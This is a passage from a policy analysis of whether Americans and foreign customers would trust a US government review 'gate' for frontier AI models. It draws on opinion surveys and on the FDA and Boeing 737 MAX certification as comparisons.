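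Across the seven countries, people chose safety-first proposals 12 points more often than innovation-first ones (about 56% to 44%). The gap between government and private authority was only about a quarter as large (roughly 51.5% to 48.5%). Americans strongly preferred safety and also preferred government authority, but had no clear preference between national and international regulation. Even the less popular features received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, so most people seemed to prefer almost any regulation to none.

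Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, with its emphasis on innovation and the market, does not match what Americans want. Their evidence is good on safety but weaker on who should be in charge. In the workplace, where most people encounter AI, participants across the seven countries had no clear preference between government and firms. The experiment did not cover the release of a general-purpose model, and it described a generic "government" with no president, party or record.

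In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), researchers at the policy research organisation RAND, report a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted in March and April 2025. Most respondents wanted the most capable AI systems to be supervised. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of supervision at six or more, and 48% rated it ten. The survey then asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The options were a foreign government, a multinational partnership, a public-private partnership, private firms, the US government, no oversight and "none of the above".

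"None of the above" was the most common single answer. Among people who chose an institution, more than half preferred one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, which is probably right for many respondents. But someone who distrusted every institution on the list would also choose it, and the survey provides no way to distinguish the two groups.

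People who rated monitoring as more important were more likely to name an institution they trusted. Each extra point on the ten-point scale raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23% and the odds of choosing the US government by about 12%, but lowered the odds of choosing private firms by about 9%. Support for monitoring was therefore linked more strongly to choosing a multinational partnership than to choosing the US government, even though most Americans in the same survey wanted the United States to lead the world in AI.

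The question is an imperfect measure of trust in a government gate, because managing and operating an AI system is different from checking it. A respondent might reject government-run AI and still want officials to inspect a private company's model before its release.

### Supporting rules without trusting the government

Researchers also disagree about whether people who trust the government are more likely to want rules for AI. Lundgren and Tallberg asked how far people agreed that AI "requires regulation" and found that trust in government did not predict the answer after they adjusted for other characteristics and opinions. People who saw AI as risky or knew more about it were more supportive of regulation.

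Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, seem to have found the opposite. They used the AIMS survey, which asked 1,099 American adults about AI between May and July 2023. People with more trust in government were more likely to support slowing AI development or banning some advanced AI. An increase of one standard deviation in trust was associated with increases of 0.23 standard deviations in support for slowing down and 0.20 in support for bans. These associations fell to 0.16 and 0.12 when the researchers accounted for how risky people thought AI was.

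The disagreement probably comes mostly from how Bullock and colleagues measured trust. They averaged answers to three questions, only one of which was about how much people trusted governments. The other two were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI and enforce the rules. Someone could answer yes to both and still expect officials to use that power badly. The index therefore partly measures whether people think regulation can work, and people who think it can are, unsurprisingly, more willing to support it.

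Support for slowing down had a negative simple correlation with the single question about trust (−0.28) and almost none with the index (−0.05). The positive link appeared only after the researchers adjusted for trust in AI companies and in AI itself.

An example shows how that can happen. Ann trusts both the government and AI companies, so she sees little need for a slowdown. Bill trusts neither and wants a slowdown because he fears the companies. Carla distrusts the companies but trusts the government, so she wants a slowdown and expects officials to manage it well. If there are many more Anns than Carlas, people who trust the government will, on average, support a slowdown less than people who don't. But among people who distrust the companies equally, such as Bill and Carla, those who trust the government may support a slowdown more.

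Lundgren and Tallberg also adjusted for trust in technology firms, so that adjustment alone does not explain why the results conflict. They measured a milder opinion, since a person can think AI requires regulation without wanting to ban anything. They also pooled responses from seven countries and surveyed people more than two years later, after many more had used chatbots.

Neither study justifies treating support for regulation as trust in the regulator. In the conjoint study, people who distrusted the government wanted AI regulated about as much as those who trusted it. Officials who cite polls to justify a gate can fairly say that the public wants rules for AI companies, but they cannot infer that the public will believe their judgment of a model.

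### Drug approval

A gate might earn trust after it opens, even if people start out sceptical. Pollsters themselves use the FDA as the example. AIPI compared AI safety review to the way officials review new drugs, and 68% of respondents preferred this approach, while 20% chose light-touch oversight.

Congress gave the FDA much of its modern power in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence that it was safe. The new law required companies to prove that a drug worked before they could sell it. Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide frustrated its manufacturer, but the public could later see that she was right, and the agency's reputation owed a great deal to that decision.

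That reputation can suffer quickly when people suspect political interference. In May 2020, Pew found that 72% of Americans would definitely or probably get a Covid-19 vaccine if one were available. By September the figure was 51%, and 78% worried more that approval would move too fast than too slowly. Trump had accused people at the FDA of delaying trials until after the election. In November, after the first successful trial results, the share willing to get vaccinated rose to 60%.

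The FDA had the same power to refuse a vaccine throughout those months, so having a gate was not enough to keep people confident. Pew's figures do not prove that political pressure caused the fall, since people were also hearing about new vaccines and the course of the pandemic. But they suggest that the public could also lose confidence in an AI gate whose decisions come from the White House and whose rules the public cannot read.

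A trusted gate can also do harm. In 1995, the FDA approved the painkiller OxyContin with a label stating that its slow absorption was believed to reduce the risk of abuse. Doctors who relied on that statement trusted the drug more than it deserved, so by O'Neill's standard the approval failed even where it made people confident.

### Aircraft certification before and after the 737 MAX

Aviation shows what happens to a respected gate after a serious mistake. Regulators in other countries had long given great weight to the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of American aircraft. For Boeing's 737 MAX, the agency delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

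China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the second crash, the European Union a day later, and the United States a day after that. The American regulator cleared the aircraft to return in November 2020, but European regulators did their own review and waited until January 2021. Congress tightened the rules on delegating certification to manufacturers.

Other regulators had trusted the American gate because of its record, but they stopped accepting its word when they learned how it had reached this decision. They were able to stop because they had enough engineers to do their own checks. Few governments have enough people to test a frontier model, and even CAISI is short of staff. If CAISI had to rely heavily on developers' own tests, a missed danger could damage its reputation in the same way.

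The MAX also shows how far people's statements can differ from their behaviour. The New York Times reported in 2019 that 40% of regular flyers in Boeing's research were unwilling to fly on the MAX. The aircraft now carries passengers every day. Some of those flyers may trust it again, but others may not check which aircraft they are on or may take it because the ticket is cheap. Passengers' return to the MAX therefore does not show that regulators restored their trust.

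Air travellers also soon have evidence about whether certification works, because airliners make tens of thousands of flights a day and a crash is impossible to hide. If an AI gate meant to prevent a rare catastrophe went ten years without one, the public could not easily tell whether the gate had worked, the models had never been that dangerous or the country had been lucky. The public could judge the gate by how it handled smaller cases, such as the June dispute, but only if officials published their reasons.

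### Labels, promises and measured changes

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues tested whether a certification label makes people trust AI. They interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about imaginary AI systems with and without a label. The label raised both trust and willingness to use AI, more so where more was at stake, such as in medical decisions.

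That is encouraging for a gatekeeper, but participants only said what they would do. When Erlei and colleagues observed paid choices, accuracy labels did not make people use AI more. Participants in a study by Fregosi and colleagues readily believed inaccurate confidence scores. If people believe certificates as readily, a certificate could raise trust even if the certifier had done poor work, at least until something went wrong.

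Surveys about laws have the same limitation. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that 72% of people in Britain said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the institutes' previous survey. But people are often poor at predicting their own reactions, so laws may not have that effect.

The limited evidence on whether the American gate has changed public opinion is not encouraging. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, after Washington suspended two models, delayed another and adopted a framework, 64% of adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was developing too fast. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who wanted more regulation rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026.

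These comparisons are rough because Pew and AP-NORC worded their questions differently. The models also became much more capable over the same months, which could have worried people more and hidden any reassurance from the gate. Many Americans barely noticed the gate, judging by the 56% in Verasight's poll who did not know enough about the June dispute to take sides, and it is unlikely to reassure people who have not heard of it. Still, the figures are evidence against any claim that the gate has already calmed the public.

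A published gate could provide a better test. Researchers could survey the same people about a model before and after officials announced a decision, giving a randomly chosen half the reasons for it. This would show whether the reasons changed people's trust, and whether people who became more trusting also used the model more. Researchers would need to include a refusal to learn whether the trust was well placed. If people trusted models more after every approval but were no warier after a refusal, the gate would in effect be promoting the models.

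Publishing reasons would not persuade everyone. A study by AP-NORC (2026) and the nonprofit USAFacts found that the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal health care information had fallen from 26% to 16% since 2024. People who doubt that information may also doubt the government's test results for an AI model. That is a reason to let an outside verifier publish its own findings alongside the government's.

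### Customers abroad

Foreigners have more reason than Americans to distrust an American gate, since they cannot vote for the people who run it. Lutnick's June letter applied even to citizens of allied countries, and American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back. A bank in Frankfurt could have thought the model was fully reliable and still concluded that depending on it was risky.

There is little evidence about what such customers did next. Leicht predicts that Chinese models would be an attractive backup, but a company that buys a backup may keep using Claude as well. American models may also be good enough that customers abroad accept the risk of another shutdown. If so, their continued purchases would be a sign of reliance rather than trust in Washington.

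The conjoint experiment suggests that a purely American gate would start at a disadvantage abroad. Six months before the shutdown, participants in Britain, Germany, India, Brazil and South Africa all preferred international to national regulation. In the AIPI poll, 55% of American voters supported working with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI and 26% opposed it, even though respondents were told that foreign governments might gain influence over American companies.

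Shared testing would help only if it affected the decision. By Anthropic's account, Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. British customers still lost access to the model on June 12, along with everyone else.
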